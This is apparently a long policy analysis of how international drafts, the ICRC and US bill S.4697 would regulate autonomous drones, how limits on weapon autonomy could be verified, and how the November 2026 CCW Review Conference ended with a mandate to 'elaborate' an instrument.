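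Sari thinks lists of functions are the wrong approach because people and machines share each function. Before launch, people decide which targets are lawful, build the profile the software will look for and set the confidence level it needs for a match. After launch, the software finds a particular object that fits. Sari would therefore return to "select and engage" and treat identification as part of selection. This seems the best option because it puts the boundary at the choice of the particular target, and a token human contribution wouldn't change that boundary.

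S.4697 has broad definitions, but it wouldn't ban everything they cover. The bill has a separate category for semi-autonomous weapons, defined much as in the Pentagon's directive. A drone with target lock fits both the autonomous and semi-autonomous categories, but this overlap has limited consequences because the main design rules apply to both if the weapon uses AI to recommend, prioritise or engage targets.

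The rules in Schiff's bill are stricter than the Geneva elements. The armed forces would have to name a commander accountable for each engagement or class of engagements. They would also have to keep records of targeting data, the system's decision logic and the operators' actions, detailed enough for a later review. This is close to the traceability that American diplomats resisted in Geneva three months after Schiff introduced the bill.

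### What the ICRC would add

The December draft comes close to the ICRC's proposed ban on unpredictable weapons, since it prohibits using a weapon when users can't anticipate and limit its effects. But the draft's test depends on the circumstances of each use, whereas the ICRC's proposal would ban some weapons altogether. Under the draft, a weapon that is too unpredictable to use in a town might be allowed in an empty desert, so an army could keep buying it.

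In a working paper for the final session, the ICRC (2026) also recommended prohibiting autonomous weapons "designed or used to target humans directly". Neither the December draft nor the accounts of the September text contain this ban. The words "or used" matter because the same drone may be able to recognise both tanks and soldiers, and a rule about design alone would allow an army to buy it to attack tanks and later use it against infantry.

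The December draft says states should restrict the use of these weapons to "military objects". The negotiators probably didn't mean to advise against targeting people, though a strict reader could take the phrase that way too, since a soldier isn't an object. The stated purpose is to reduce harm to civilians, and a major limit on attacking soldiers would hardly depend on one noun in a list of recommended measures.

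"Military objects" is also vaguer than the ICRC's limit to objectives that are military by nature. It could include a civilian truck that soldiers are temporarily using, which the ICRC's limit would exclude.

Even so, the ICRC urged governments to adopt the draft and start negotiating a treaty based on it. It regarded its own proposals as additions to that treaty, not as conditions for adopting the draft.

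### A drone homing on a target its pilot has marked

The December draft probably doesn't cover this drone, because the pilot has identified and selected the truck and the software only completes the attack. The September text is more explicit. Before the adoption, the Chair recorded that it doesn't cover attacks on a specific target or group that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined. If the drone is excluded, the recommended limits on area, time and deactivation don't apply, but international humanitarian law still does. An army may use the drone if the truck is a lawful target and the attack meets the usual rules on proportionality and precautions.

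This matches American practice. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that the Pentagon classes "fire and forget" weapons as semi-autonomous. Under S.4697, the drone would count as autonomous because it engages without further intervention, but the bill would still permit the attack.

The wording is less clear for a drone that can also search for targets by itself. For the United States, such a weapon's category depends on how an army uses it, which *Agenda item 5(b)* (2020) explains with the example of a missile that can recognise tanks. The Chair's recorded explanation instead starts from what a system "is capable of", whatever its makers designed it for. Yet the exclusion for chosen targets depends on what people did in a particular attack. The most sensible way to combine the capability test with this exclusion is to treat the drone as an autonomous weapon unless someone has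 picked the target, though a government could argue that capability alone is decisive.

A drone's tracking software can also switch to a similar vehicle that passes close by. If the switch is an error, the drone has missed the target its pilot chose, much as a shell might. But if engineers programmed the drone to look for another truck after losing the first, the drone has selected the second truck itself, and the pilot's marking of the first no longer excludes the drone from the draft's description of an autonomous weapon.

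### A munition searching an area for a type of vehicle

Both versions cover this weapon. People have chosen the type of vehicle, but the munition selects which one to hit, and the Chair stated that a system isn't excluded just because people chose the category of target. Harpy would be covered for the same reason.

Neither version of the draft rules bans the weapon outright. A commander could send it after tanks in an empty desert for half an hour, with a boundary, a limit of one strike and a timer to end the search. Sending it after pickup trucks in a busy town would almost certainly break the rules on distinction and on anticipating effects. The ICRC would allow the attack on tanks but not one on pickup trucks, however busy or empty the area.

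Many real missions would fall in between. In the earlier example of ten drones over farmland, the commander could expect the software to flag one civilian vehicle on average, and so had anticipated the effect. Governments already disagree about whether that effect is also "limited" as IHL requires, and the drafts contain no maximum error rate that would settle the question.

The December draft also leaves unclear which judgements a person has to make. It calls for "assessment of legal obligations by a human", which Sari says could mean either that a person must answer for the assessment or that a person must carry out all of it. Sari argues that the second reading would make almost any munition that searches for targets unlawful, because nobody can check a particular vehicle before the munition has found it. The ICRC would answer that a person can still judge beforehand whether every vehicle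 the munition might attack in a small area would be a lawful target. That may work in the desert, but where vehicles come and go, the person would be guessing.

If an uncrewed weapon loses communications, S.4697 prohibits it from selecting and engaging targets, groups or types of target that an authorised operator hasn't previously selected. This seems meant to stop the munition from continuing its search under jamming. But the operator did select the type of vehicle, and the bill doesn't make clear whether that is enough.

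### A group that divides targets among its members

The drafts don't mention swarms. The December description refers to "one or more weapons" and the components integrated with them, so a group of drones can count as a single system. That system could also include a computer on the ground that assigns the targets.

If a commander has approved ten particular tanks and the drones decide only which drone attacks which tank, the September text probably doesn't cover the drones, because people have determined the specific group of targets. An army may then use the drones under ordinary IHL, without the added limits. This is a weakness, because the harm to civilians can depend on which drone strikes which tank.

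The text covers drones that are allowed to add tanks nobody approved to their targets. Several delegations wanted a clearer boundary. According to the United Nations transcript, Bangladesh argued for "a group of specific targets" instead of "a specific group of targets", so that people would have to determine each target and not only the group. The Chair kept "specific group of targets" and gave the example of a formation that personnel have identified. Under that reading, a commander can approve a tank company without approving each tank.

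Ireland warned that such approval gets less reliable the longer a weapon operates and the farther it travels. The Chair's explanation sets no expiry time for the commander's decision, so it doesn't settle the earlier case of a formation that scatters before the drones arrive. Brazil's proposal to tie the exclusion to the time and circumstances of the attack would have dealt with this problem, but the explanation doesn't include it.

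The limit on engagements is also ambiguous for groups that do count as autonomous weapons. If a commander allows three strikes, a group of ten drones could make three in total or three each, which is 30. A limit for the whole group is safer but requires the drones to signal one another when they strike. If jamming cuts communication between two halves of the group, each half could make three strikes, for a total of six. A treaty would need to specify that the limit applies to the whole group, and that drones that lose contact divide the remaining strikes or stop attacking.

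| Case | December and September texts | ICRC's proposals | S.4697 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone homing on a marked target | Probably outside; IHL applies | Outside; IHL applies | Autonomous, but allowed |
| Munition searching for tanks | Inside; allowed if effects are foreseeable and limited | Allowed under strict limits | Allowed with a link; unclear without one |
| Munition searching for pickup trucks | Inside; hard to use lawfully near civilians | Not allowed | Same as for tanks, subject to IHL |
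| Group dividing targets that people approved | Probably outside; IHL applies | Probably outside; IHL applies | Autonomous, but allowed |
| Group adding tanks by itself | Inside; allowed if effects are foreseeable and limited | Allowed under strict limits | Needs a commander's review for targets not already authorised |

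## Whether limits on autonomy can be verified

The draft rules distinguish between a drone that homes in on a truck its pilot has marked and one that picks its own truck, but the two can be the same aircraft with the same camera and computer. Kallenborn (2025) points out in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* that the only difference may be a software setting. An inspector can't see that setting from outside, and a technician can change it after the inspector leaves.

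Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe how arms inspectors distinguished two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, that looked identical from outside, although a treaty banned only the SS-20. The inspectors measured neutrons from the warheads. No comparable measurement exists for software, and researchers can't yet interpret neural networks well enough to prove what a network will do.

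### Six ways of checking

| Method | What it would reveal | What it would expose | How a government could evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| National legal review | Which uses the government considers lawful | Test data and intended targets, if published | Approve leniently, or skip reviews of updates |
| Shared test results | How often the software errs in the tested conditions | Conditions in which it fails | Choose easy tests, or field a different version |
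| Sealed strike records | Whether a person ordered a particular strike | Video and tactics, after a delay | Leave strikes unrecorded |
| Inspection of software or development | What the drone can do on the day of the inspection | Code and its weaknesses | Change the software afterwards |
| Examination of wreckage | Sensors, computers and radios, and sometimes flight logs | The attacker's technology | Encrypt or erase the memory |
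| Limits on range, payload or size | Whether the drone is within those limits | Dimensions, numbers and bases | Replace explosive with fuel, or launch from closer |

Legal reviews and test results are only as reliable as the government that supplies them. United Nations investigators called for reliability testing in 2010 and transparent legal reviews in 2013, according to Blanchard and Goussac (2025), in *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems*. If a government published an overall error rate without naming the conditions that cause its software to make errors, other governments couldn't tell whether the tests had been hard.

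Physical limits are the easiest to check, but they don't measure autonomy. The Missile Technology Control Regime, an arrangement among exporting countries, covers drones with a range of 300 kilometres or more. An FPV drone that chose its own targets would fall far below that threshold, while an early Geran, which couldn't choose any, was far above it. A ban on all armed drones would be simpler to verify (Altmann 2024, *Verification Is Possible*), but too many countries already own them.

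### Inspecting the software

Armies are unlikely to let foreign inspectors read all of a weapon's code. Mittelsteadt (2021), in *AI Verification*, suggests that armies show inspectors only the parts that control the use of force and keep the rest secret. Inspectors would trace where a command to fire can come from, and the weapon would pass if only a human operator could give that command.

The inspectors would also keep a *hash* of the code they had examined. A hash is a short string that a standard formula computes from a file, and one common formula produces 64 characters however long the file is. Changing a single character of the code would produce a very different hash, and nobody can practically reconstruct the code from the hash. If the weapon's code gave a different hash at the next inspection, the inspectors would know that someone had changed it.

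Mittelsteadt's method suits a drone that fires missiles better than a one-way attack drone. A missile-firing drone has a release mechanism that engineers can isolate from its other systems. A one-way drone attacks by steering into its target, so its flight software is part of the weapon. Some makers also update their software nightly or weekly, which would keep changing the hash. Engineers could separate the code that requires human approval from the recognition model and leave that code unchanged, but inspectors would still be sampling from millions of drones.

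Checking a drone for AI chips reveals less. Kallenborn considers the absence of such a chip strong evidence that a drone isn't autonomous, but Mittelsteadt warns that an ordinary processor may be enough to make a small drone autonomous. Mittelsteadt seems right, since Harpy was finding radars decades before these chips existed. The presence of a chip also proves little, as the V2U shows.

Inspectors could also look for signs of a development programme. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, a paper for a group of academics who campaign for robot arms control, Gubrud and Altmann (2013) argue that large-scale testing would be hard to conceal. That is plausible in peacetime but less convincing in a war where both armies test new software at the front on types of drone they already use.

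### Sealing a record of each strike

Gubrud and Altmann conclude that nobody can realistically prove beforehand that a weapon has no autonomous mode. They propose checking afterwards whether a person ordered each attack. The control station would record what the operator saw, the commands, the names of the operator and commander, and a video of the operator's hands on the controls. It would then compute a time-stamped hash of the record.

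The army would keep the record of each strike, and an international body would collect only the record's hash, which contains no usable intelligence. Months later, the body could ask for the records of strikes chosen at random or because something looked suspicious. If a record still produced the same hash, nobody had altered it since the strike.

If one recorded strike in 100 lacked human approval, a random check of 300 records would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. But an army that wanted to cheat would not record those strikes. Inspectors would do better to start from an attack that the other side has reported and demand the matching record. The army would then have to explain a missing record, although it could deny that the drone was its own.

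A valid hash also doesn't show that the operator exercised any judgement. An operator who approved 30 strikes after a glance at each would still produce records with valid hashes.

One-way drones are the hardest case for this scheme. A reusable drone would carry its own sealed recorder, whose records inspectors could compare with those at the control station. A one-way drone would destroy its recorder, so Altmann suggests that it send its data to the station before impact and that the station compute both hashes. This would avoid putting an expensive recorder on a $500 drone, but the same army's equipment would produce both hashes, so one would no longer be an independent check on the other.

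Jamming could also block the drone's last message. This matters less for target lock, because the pilot marks the target while the link still works. But a drone that keeps searching after it loses contact may leave no record of which target it chose. Altmann acknowledges that researchers still have to devise rules for weapons that destroy themselves and study how armies might cheat.

Altmann designed the scheme for a treaty that requires human control of every attack, but the Geneva drafts would allow some drones to choose targets within limits. For those drones, an army could seal the mission settings (target types, area, duration and number of strikes) before launch, when jamming can't interfere. Investigators could later establish what the commander had authorised, but not whether the drone stayed within those settings.

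### Reading the wreckage

Investigators can examine wreckage without the attacker's cooperation, and may recover flight logs or images as well as hardware. Kallenborn suggests that a drone with no apparent means of receiving commands probably operated autonomously. But the first Gerans had no such means either, and they flew to coordinates that planners had chosen.

A drone's behaviour before impact offers further clues. Drones that react faster than a person could, or a swarm that splits into more groups than an army could plausibly find operators for, would justify a closer look. Neither would be proof, since drones that divide up targets a commander has approved might behave the same way.

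### What two treaties suggest

The Chemical Weapons Convention relies heavily on inspections. Its members declare their production and storage sites, and inspectors visit them, take samples and compare the declarations with trade records, according to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that members have declared 97 production facilities and that inspectors have verified the destruction of most of them. A member that suspects another of cheating can request a surprise "challenge inspection", but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that none has taken place.

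Chemical weapons inspections work partly because chemicals leave traces, and because a stockpile of nerve agent for use in war is itself a violation. A drone factory is legal, and its products look the same whichever software they later receive. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes inspections of military factories as highly feasible, with political will and secrecy as the main obstacles. But that assessment concerns searches for exceptionally powerful new weapons, which are easier to detect than a changed software setting.

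The Chemical Weapons Convention's investigations of attacks are a better model for drones than its inspections of declared sites. Syria joined the convention in 2013 and declared its chemical weapons, but international investigators later concluded that its air force had gone on using sarin and chlorine. Inspections had not prevented this, and investigators needed evidence from the attacks to establish who was responsible. A treaty on autonomous weapons could likewise create a team to investigate suspicious strikes, though the team would need strike records because it would have no chemical traces to analyse.

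The 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines, which governments negotiated outside the CCW, has no permanent inspectorate. Members destroy their stocks, report on their progress and pass laws that punish violations. It provides for inquiries into suspected breaches, but Gubrud and Altmann describe a campaigners' publication, now called Landmine Monitor, as the treaty's verification system in practice.

The landmine ban has come under severe strain. The withdrawals of Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, the first from the treaty, took effect in 2026, according to MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026). Three other countries have recently joined, and the treaty now has 162 members. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports that Ukraine announced it was suspending the treaty, which the treaty doesn't allow, and that Landmine Monitor found Ukraine had used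 mines. Russia, which never joined, uses mines widely.

Better inspections would not have prevented the withdrawals or the suspension, because the five countries left openly and Ukraine notified the United Nations of its decision. Members that feel threatened could also leave a treaty on drones, even if inspectors could reliably verify compliance.

Stigma also works best when outsiders can recognise a violation. A deminer can identify a banned mine, but a campaigner who finds a burnt-out truck can't tell whether a pilot or the drone itself chose it as a target. Campaigners could monitor laws, purchases and public statements on drones, but they would have more trouble monitoring strikes.

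### Export controls and Russian drones

Export controls are meant to keep parts from weapons makers. They can't distinguish autonomous drones from piloted ones that use the same chips, but they could make both scarcer or more expensive. Russia is a demanding test of these controls because 39 countries coordinate theirs against it.

*Tracking the Components of Missiles and UAVs Used by Russia in Ukraine* (Hayes, 2025) presents some of the best evidence, which comes from Conflict Armament Research, a British organisation that examines recovered weapons and traces their parts. In 20 drones of the Shahed-136 family, investigators identified the makers of more than 1,400 components, all but 15 of which were foreign. The investigators see only part of the wreckage, and some of the chips are counterfeit, but these problems could hardly explain so large a foreign share.

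Many of the parts in Russian drones are too new to have come from stocks that Russia built up before the invasion. Yurchenko (2026), in *Freshly made European, American components found in Russian drones attacking Ukraine*, reports on a jet-powered Geran-4 that Ukraine shot down in August 2026. Of the 12 parts with a readable date, 7 were from 2026, 3 from 2025 and 2 from 2024. The findings come from Ukrainian intelligence, which wants stricter sanctions, but anyone with access to the parts could check the date codes.

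| Drone | Foreign components identified | American | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geran-4, August 2026 | 98 | 76 | 10 |
| Geran-5, September 2026 | 115 | 81 | 11 |

These counts come from *Russia's newest strike drones still depend on Western technology* (Shumlianskyi, 2026). The Geran-4 appears to be the drone Yurchenko describes. Russia has replaced more Western parts in the older Geran-2, where Chinese components made up 65 percent of the foreign electronics by May 2026.

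Hayes finds no evidence that the manufacturers sold directly to Russia after the invasion. The parts are usually diverted further down the supply chain, among distributors and traders, and many pass through China or Hong Kong. The lists of restricted goods are evidently not the main gap, since a priority list from the G7 and the European Union covers more than 90 percent of the components that investigators checked from three types of weapon.

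China restricts the sale of drone parts for military use in Russia or Ukraine. Yet Nordsint's *Gone Fishing* (2026), an investigation with The Insider, found Chinese companies willing to supply a customer who said the parts were for the Russian military. Chips can also reach Russia inside other products. According to Defence Blog's *Ukraine finds NVIDIA, Sony parts in Russian AI-powered drone*, the Nvidia processor in the Russian V2U drone was part of a small Chinese-built computer.

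Controls have had some effect. Ukraine's sanctions commissioner, Vladyslav Vlasiuk, said that Dutch components had almost disappeared from newer Russian drones and called this direct proof that cooperation works (Ukrainska Pravda's *New foreign-made components discovered in Russian drones* (2026)). The decline may be proof of that, but it doesn't show that Russia built fewer drones, because engineers could have switched to another country's parts.

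Shumlianskyi writes that evading sanctions complicates deliveries and raises Russia's costs, without saying by how much. If a $35,000 drone contained $3,000 worth of foreign electronics and smuggling doubled their price, the drone would cost about 9 percent more. That would be a nuisance to Russia but wouldn't stop production. In August 2026 Russia reportedly planned to build 11,000 strike drones in a month (TechRadar, *Ukraine claims it found over 5,000 foreign-made components*, 2026), though nobody knows how many it would have built without the controls.

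### Whether an uncheckable rule is worth having

If nobody can check compliance with a rule, governments that ignore it gain an advantage over those that follow it. Altmann adds that fear of being cheated tempts even honest governments to cheat. The treaty banning biological weapons shows the danger of having no formal verification, because the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme while belonging to it.

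Other bans have held fairly well without inspections. Gubrud and Altmann cite those on expanding bullets, blinding lasers and weapons whose fragments X-rays can't detect. But armies gave up little by accepting these bans, so the bans are weak evidence that limits on drone autonomy would also hold without inspections.

Law can influence armies even without inspectors. Officers train soldiers to follow it, and military lawyers use it when they advise on attacks. Defence ministries can write it into contracts, so that engineers build a boundary, a timer and a recorder into weapons from the start. Prosecutors can use it years later, when a witness comes forward or an archive opens. Gubrud and Altmann want national laws that punish violations and require soldiers to report them and refuse to take part.

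Large violations are also harder to hide than small ones. Mittelsteadt cites the American arms negotiator Paul Nitze's standard that verification should detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond. A few unapproved strikes would probably escape notice. An army that relied on thousands of autonomous drones would need programmers, instructors and manuals, and any of these could reveal the violation.

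A ban on weapons that can choose their own targets would mainly restrain governments that comply voluntarily, because others could hide that ability in software until they wanted to use it. Rules on how armies use these weapons are easier to enforce, since each attack has a commander, a place and a time. Requiring armies to keep strike records would help even without an international inspectorate, because national courts could examine those records.

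## How the Geneva talks reached their November 2026 outcome

Any government can order its own army to keep strike records, but making that an international duty through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) would take the consent of all 128 parties. The same requirement shaped the talks on autonomous weapons from the first expert meeting in 2014 to the decision of 21 November 2026, when delegates agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028 but did not agree to negotiate a treaty.

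### How the CCW makes rules

The 1980 convention contains few rules on particular weapons. Most are in its five protocols, which cover fragments that X-rays can't detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosive remnants of war. A protocol binds only the states that accept it. The one on blinding lasers had 111 parties in May 2026, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report on the November decision. Magnus Løvold, who writes for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, notes in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026) that the convention's parties adopted their newest protocol in 2003.

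The parties decide by consensus, so a single objection stops a proposal. The chair asks whether anyone objects, and if nobody does, the proposal passes without a vote. The rule covers the agenda, the rules of procedure, the experts' mandate, their report and any resulting protocol, so an opponent can block a treaty at any of these stages.

A government can avoid being legally bound by a protocol by declining to join it, but the protocol would still set a standard by which allies, arms buyers and courts might judge that government. The consensus rule lets opponents prevent such a standard from forming, at least within the CCW. Defenders of the rule answer that it keeps the major military powers in the talks. South Korea made this case in September 2026, when it stressed the importance of bringing all major states into the process.

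The convention's little-used Article 8 also lets a majority of the parties call a conference on a new protocol. In September, Panama suggested exploring this option. It could get around a veto on starting talks but probably not a veto on adopting the resulting protocol, because the parties have adopted every protocol so far by consensus.

### Twelve years of preparation

Experts met informally in Geneva each year from 2014 to 2016, and the GGE held its first session in 2017. In 2019 the parties endorsed 11 guiding principles, which affirm, among other things, that IHL applies fully to autonomous weapons and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them. The principles are not binding, and both states that wanted a ban and states that wanted no new rules could accept them. At the previous review conference, in December 2021, many states asked for a mandate to negotiate but did not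 get one.

The talks next advanced in November 2023, when the parties told the GGE to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to the United Nations' *Final report* (2025). The group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, later counted 30 days of formal meetings under this mandate, ten in each year from 2024 to 2026.

Support for moving to negotiations grew as the draft took shape. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 states that considered the rolling text a "sufficient basis for negotiations". By 4 September 2026 the number had passed 70, according to *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) by Automated Decision Research, the research arm of Stop Killer Robots. The CCW's formal meetings moved more slowly. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, the parties' annual meeting in November 2025 lasted 31 minutes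 and skipped the general debate. It mainly set the dates for 2026.

### What governments wanted next

The GGE's September report left the next step to the Seventh Review Conference, due to open in Geneva on 16 November. Governments set out their positions at a preparatory meeting a week after the GGE finished. The quotations and summaries below come from the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*.

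Russia called the CCW the best possible platform and said discussing the subject elsewhere would be counterproductive. It wanted the GGE to remain "a forum for discussions". Together, these positions would confine the subject to a body where Russia has a veto and keep that body from negotiating.

The United States sounded more flexible in September. It said an instrument would need more detailed work, probably over several years, and suggested subgroups on particular legal and technical questions. It also wanted states to exchange information voluntarily on how they apply the law. It was more explicit in a working paper of 4 November. According to 日本時事新聞, it argued for a non-binding instrument because governments could implement it at once, without ratification, and revise it as technology changed. The first version would be ready by the end of 2029, and the group would report to the next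 review conference in 2031.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year. They argued that negotiators could settle the remaining differences during the negotiations, without discussing them all again first. Austria had said in September that another mandate to deliberate would solve nothing. Panama wanted to cut the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) to five days a year if it was only going to repeat earlier discussions.

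Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the conference's committee on new weapons, circulated a draft mandate on 23 October that fell between these positions. It kept the aim of a protocol but gave negotiators until 2028, with 15 days of negotiations a year.

The table gives the positions of the states that matter most, either because they make or use these weapons or because their support would give weight to a treaty.

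| Government | Position on the next mandate |
|---|---|
| Russia | More discussion within the CCW; no negotiations |
| United States | A non-binding instrument, with a first version by the end of 2029 |
| Israel | Opposed to binding rules on a short timetable |
| China | Any mandate that all parties could accept |
| India | More time to deliberate, and no parallel rules elsewhere |
| Britain | A new mandate that builds on the agreed elements and keeps broad support |
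| Germany | Further work on "a meaningful instrument" |
| France | Open to negotiations, but ready to accept less |
| Austria, Belgium and Ireland | A protocol within a year |
| Switzerland | Negotiations on a binding instrument, possibly with some non-binding parts |
| Türkiye and Ukraine | Unclear |

China told the preparatory meeting that it supports the continuous development of rules for new technologies. It also spoke of "consensus-based negotiations", but it meant negotiations about the GGE's mandate, so the statement didn't commit China to a treaty.

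European states were divided mainly over urgency, with Austria and Ireland seeing less reason to wait than France and Germany. France said the new mandate "could be a mandate for negotiations" but listed several matters for experts still to examine, including legal reviews of modified weapons and how accountability would work in practice. France and Germany had also joined Belgium and Singapore in a paper that set out options without choosing one.

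Türkiye's recorded interventions in September mostly concerned the wording of the elements. Neither Türkiye nor Ukraine was among the five states that opposed negotiations at the United Nations in October, but that doesn't show that either supported a binding treaty. Ukraine faces an awkward choice because it depends both on European governments that want new rules and on drones that those rules might restrict.

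### What the General Assembly votes show

The General Assembly decides by majority, so its votes show how much support a proposal has, which consensus decision-making can hide. On 29 October 2026 its First Committee, which handles disarmament, adopted a resolution on LAWS by 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions. Løvold reports that the resolution asked the CCW to start negotiating "an instrument" on these weapons. Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against, and 日本時事新聞 reports that China abstained.

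The vote totals had barely changed since 2023, when the committee's first resolution on these weapons passed by 164 votes to 5 with 8 abstentions. But the 2023 resolution mainly requested a report from the Secretary-General, whereas the 2026 one called for negotiations. The United States supported the 2023 resolution and opposed the 2026 one. India opposed the first but was not among the five opponents of the second.

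The 163 votes are weaker evidence of support for a treaty than campaigners sometimes suggest, because "an instrument" could be a political declaration. The numbers in news reports measure different things.

| Number of states | What they supported |
|---|---|
| More than 70 | Negotiating on the basis of the GGE's elements |
| 98 | A legally binding instrument |
| 163 | Negotiations in the CCW on an instrument of some kind |

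The figure of 98 comes from *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, a count that the campaign Stop Killer Robots published halfway through the Review Conference. Reuters puts the number at around 100. Support for binding rules is broad, but well short of the 163 votes in New York and much further from the unanimity that the Geneva talks require.

Neither General Assembly resolutions nor the Secretary-General's deadlines oblige states to negotiate. In 2023 António Guterres called on states to conclude a binding treaty by 2026. ABC News describes 2026 as the deadline for launching negotiations, a more modest goal, but states missed that one too. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to decide whether to set a new date.

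### A fight over who may speak

A dispute over observers' right to speak arose at the Review Conference before delegates discussed weapons. Organisations that are not parties to the CCW, including the European Union, the ICRC and campaign groups, attend its meetings as observers and have long been allowed to speak, but Russia disputes that they have any automatic right to do so.

Russia complained at the preparatory meeting that observers had made politicised accusations against states in 2022 and 2023, according to another United Nations transcript. It said observers should speak only on matters within their competence and without accusing anyone. It accepted the usual rules for those three days on the condition that this set no precedent. It also blamed EU countries in particular for rejecting an earlier compromise.

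Diplomats therefore expected an objection in November. The day before the opening, Løvold (2026) reported in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* that the dispute could delay the substantive debate by a day or more. *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (Arete News, 2026) describes how the argument over observers disrupted the first day, and delegates never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure. They cancelled some formal meetings and did much of the bargaining behind closed doors. According to 日本時事新聞, the parties also couldn't formally review how the convention and its protocols were working, which is the purpose of a review conference.

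Russia may sincerely object to being accused in a technical forum. But the dispute also used up time in a conference of only five days and moved the talks into closed meetings, where outsiders couldn't see who was objecting to what. The final document doesn't name the states that blocked the agenda or explain their reasons.

### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

Early in the week, a clear majority backed Schialer's proposal for a protocol by 2028. On Tuesday, Pakistan told delegates that the decision would make or break the convention's credibility. On Wednesday, the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026) urged states to act now to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force.

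*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what happened next, tracing the successive drafts.

| Time | What the draft proposed |
|---|---|
| Start of the week | Negotiating a binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same, but with every operative part in square brackets, which mark disputed text |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiating a "framework protocol" |
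| Friday night | First a protocol, then a mixed instrument "with the presumption of a protocol", then a mixed instrument without that presumption |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiating "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | Elaborating an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

The "framework protocol" puzzled delegates because the CCW is already a framework with protocols. A mixed instrument would have contained both binding and non-binding provisions. Switzerland had said in September that it could accept one.

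The supporters of a treaty made nearly all the concessions. By 2:00 they had given up any promise that the result would be binding and were trying to keep the word "negotiate". Russia reportedly still objected to that word and to "prohibitions and restrictions". Delegates in the corridors said the head of the Russian delegation had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations, which may have been true or a bargaining tactic.

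Løvold campaigns for a treaty, and the account of the closed meetings relies partly on what delegates said outside them, but other reports support its main points. Reuters writes that negotiators spent hours on a handful of words, and the conference president, Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni, confirmed that some countries had rejected the word "negotiate". On Friday afternoon, Euronews' *Russia stalls UN bid to regulate AI 'killer robots' as deadline looms* (2026) also identified Russia as the main obstacle.

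The United States' share of the responsibility is harder to determine. Løvold's title blames both Russia and the United States for chipping away at the text, but the objections recorded in the last hours are Russian. The United States had published its preference for a non-binding instrument two weeks earlier, and American diplomats did not need to block the stronger drafts as long as Russia was doing so.

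The conference ended at some point between 4:00 and 5:00 on Saturday, although the decision carries Friday's date in some accounts.

### What the parties decided

The GGE's main task under the mandate is to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The final document, CCW/CONF.VII/11, also endorses the elements that the group adopted in September. 日本時事新聞 gives the fullest summary of the rest. The instrument is to set out the IHL principles and requirements that apply to LAWS and how states should put them into practice. The group must consider how existing law applies, which measures would help states comply, and whether the law needs codifying or developing. It must then recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol.

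| | Seven states | Peru's draft | United States | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result | Protocol | Protocol | Non-binding instrument | Instrument of undecided status |
| Deadline | 2027 | 2028 | First version by the end of 2029 | Report in 2028 |
| Meeting days | 25 in 2027 | 15 a year | 10 a year | 10 a year |

In 2027, the GGE will meet on 1–5 March and from 30 August to 3 September, and its chair will report on progress to the parties' meeting on 10–12 November. The group will deliver its report to the parties in 2028. The conference put the cost of ten meeting days at $348,700 and added one full-time post to the small office that supports the convention.

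The GGE now has only 20 days over two years to turn the elements into a complete instrument and decide whether it should be binding, a question every previous mandate left open. It had 30 days to produce the elements and still had to drop several of them in the last week.

Two more decisions must pass by consensus before a protocol exists. The GGE has to agree on its report, including the recommendation on legal form, and the parties then have to adopt the protocol. Russia, the United States, or a state that found the text too weak could block either decision.

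The word "elaborate" matters less than the night's argument suggests. In 2019, on Russia's own initiative, the General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and states adopted the treaty in 2024. The Geneva mandate differs because it requires the GGE to produce an instrument, which may turn out to be a set of guidelines, rather than a convention.

### Achievement or missed opportunity

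Participants disagree about whether the conference succeeded. Thöni called the outcome a significant achievement after more than ten years of talks and said it showed that multilateral diplomacy "can still deliver concrete results". In *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (The New Indian Express, 2026), Thöni added that the next two years should clarify which weapons existing law forbids and which ones states can regulate.

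Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, also called the outcome a "significant achievement". But she acknowledged that it could be seen as either a success or a disappointment, since Guterres had hoped for a binding agreement in 2026.

In a statement on 21 November, the ICRC regretted that states had missed the opportunity to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate, 日本時事新聞 reports. It was somewhat encouraged that an overwhelming majority of states had supported one, which it considered a strong signal.

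Campaigners were harsher. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down". Beatrice Fihn, the founder of Lex International, told ABC News that it postponed the problem for two more years, and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute called it an "empty agreement". A diplomat from a country that wants new laws told Reuters that the mandate was "disappointing but could have been much worse".

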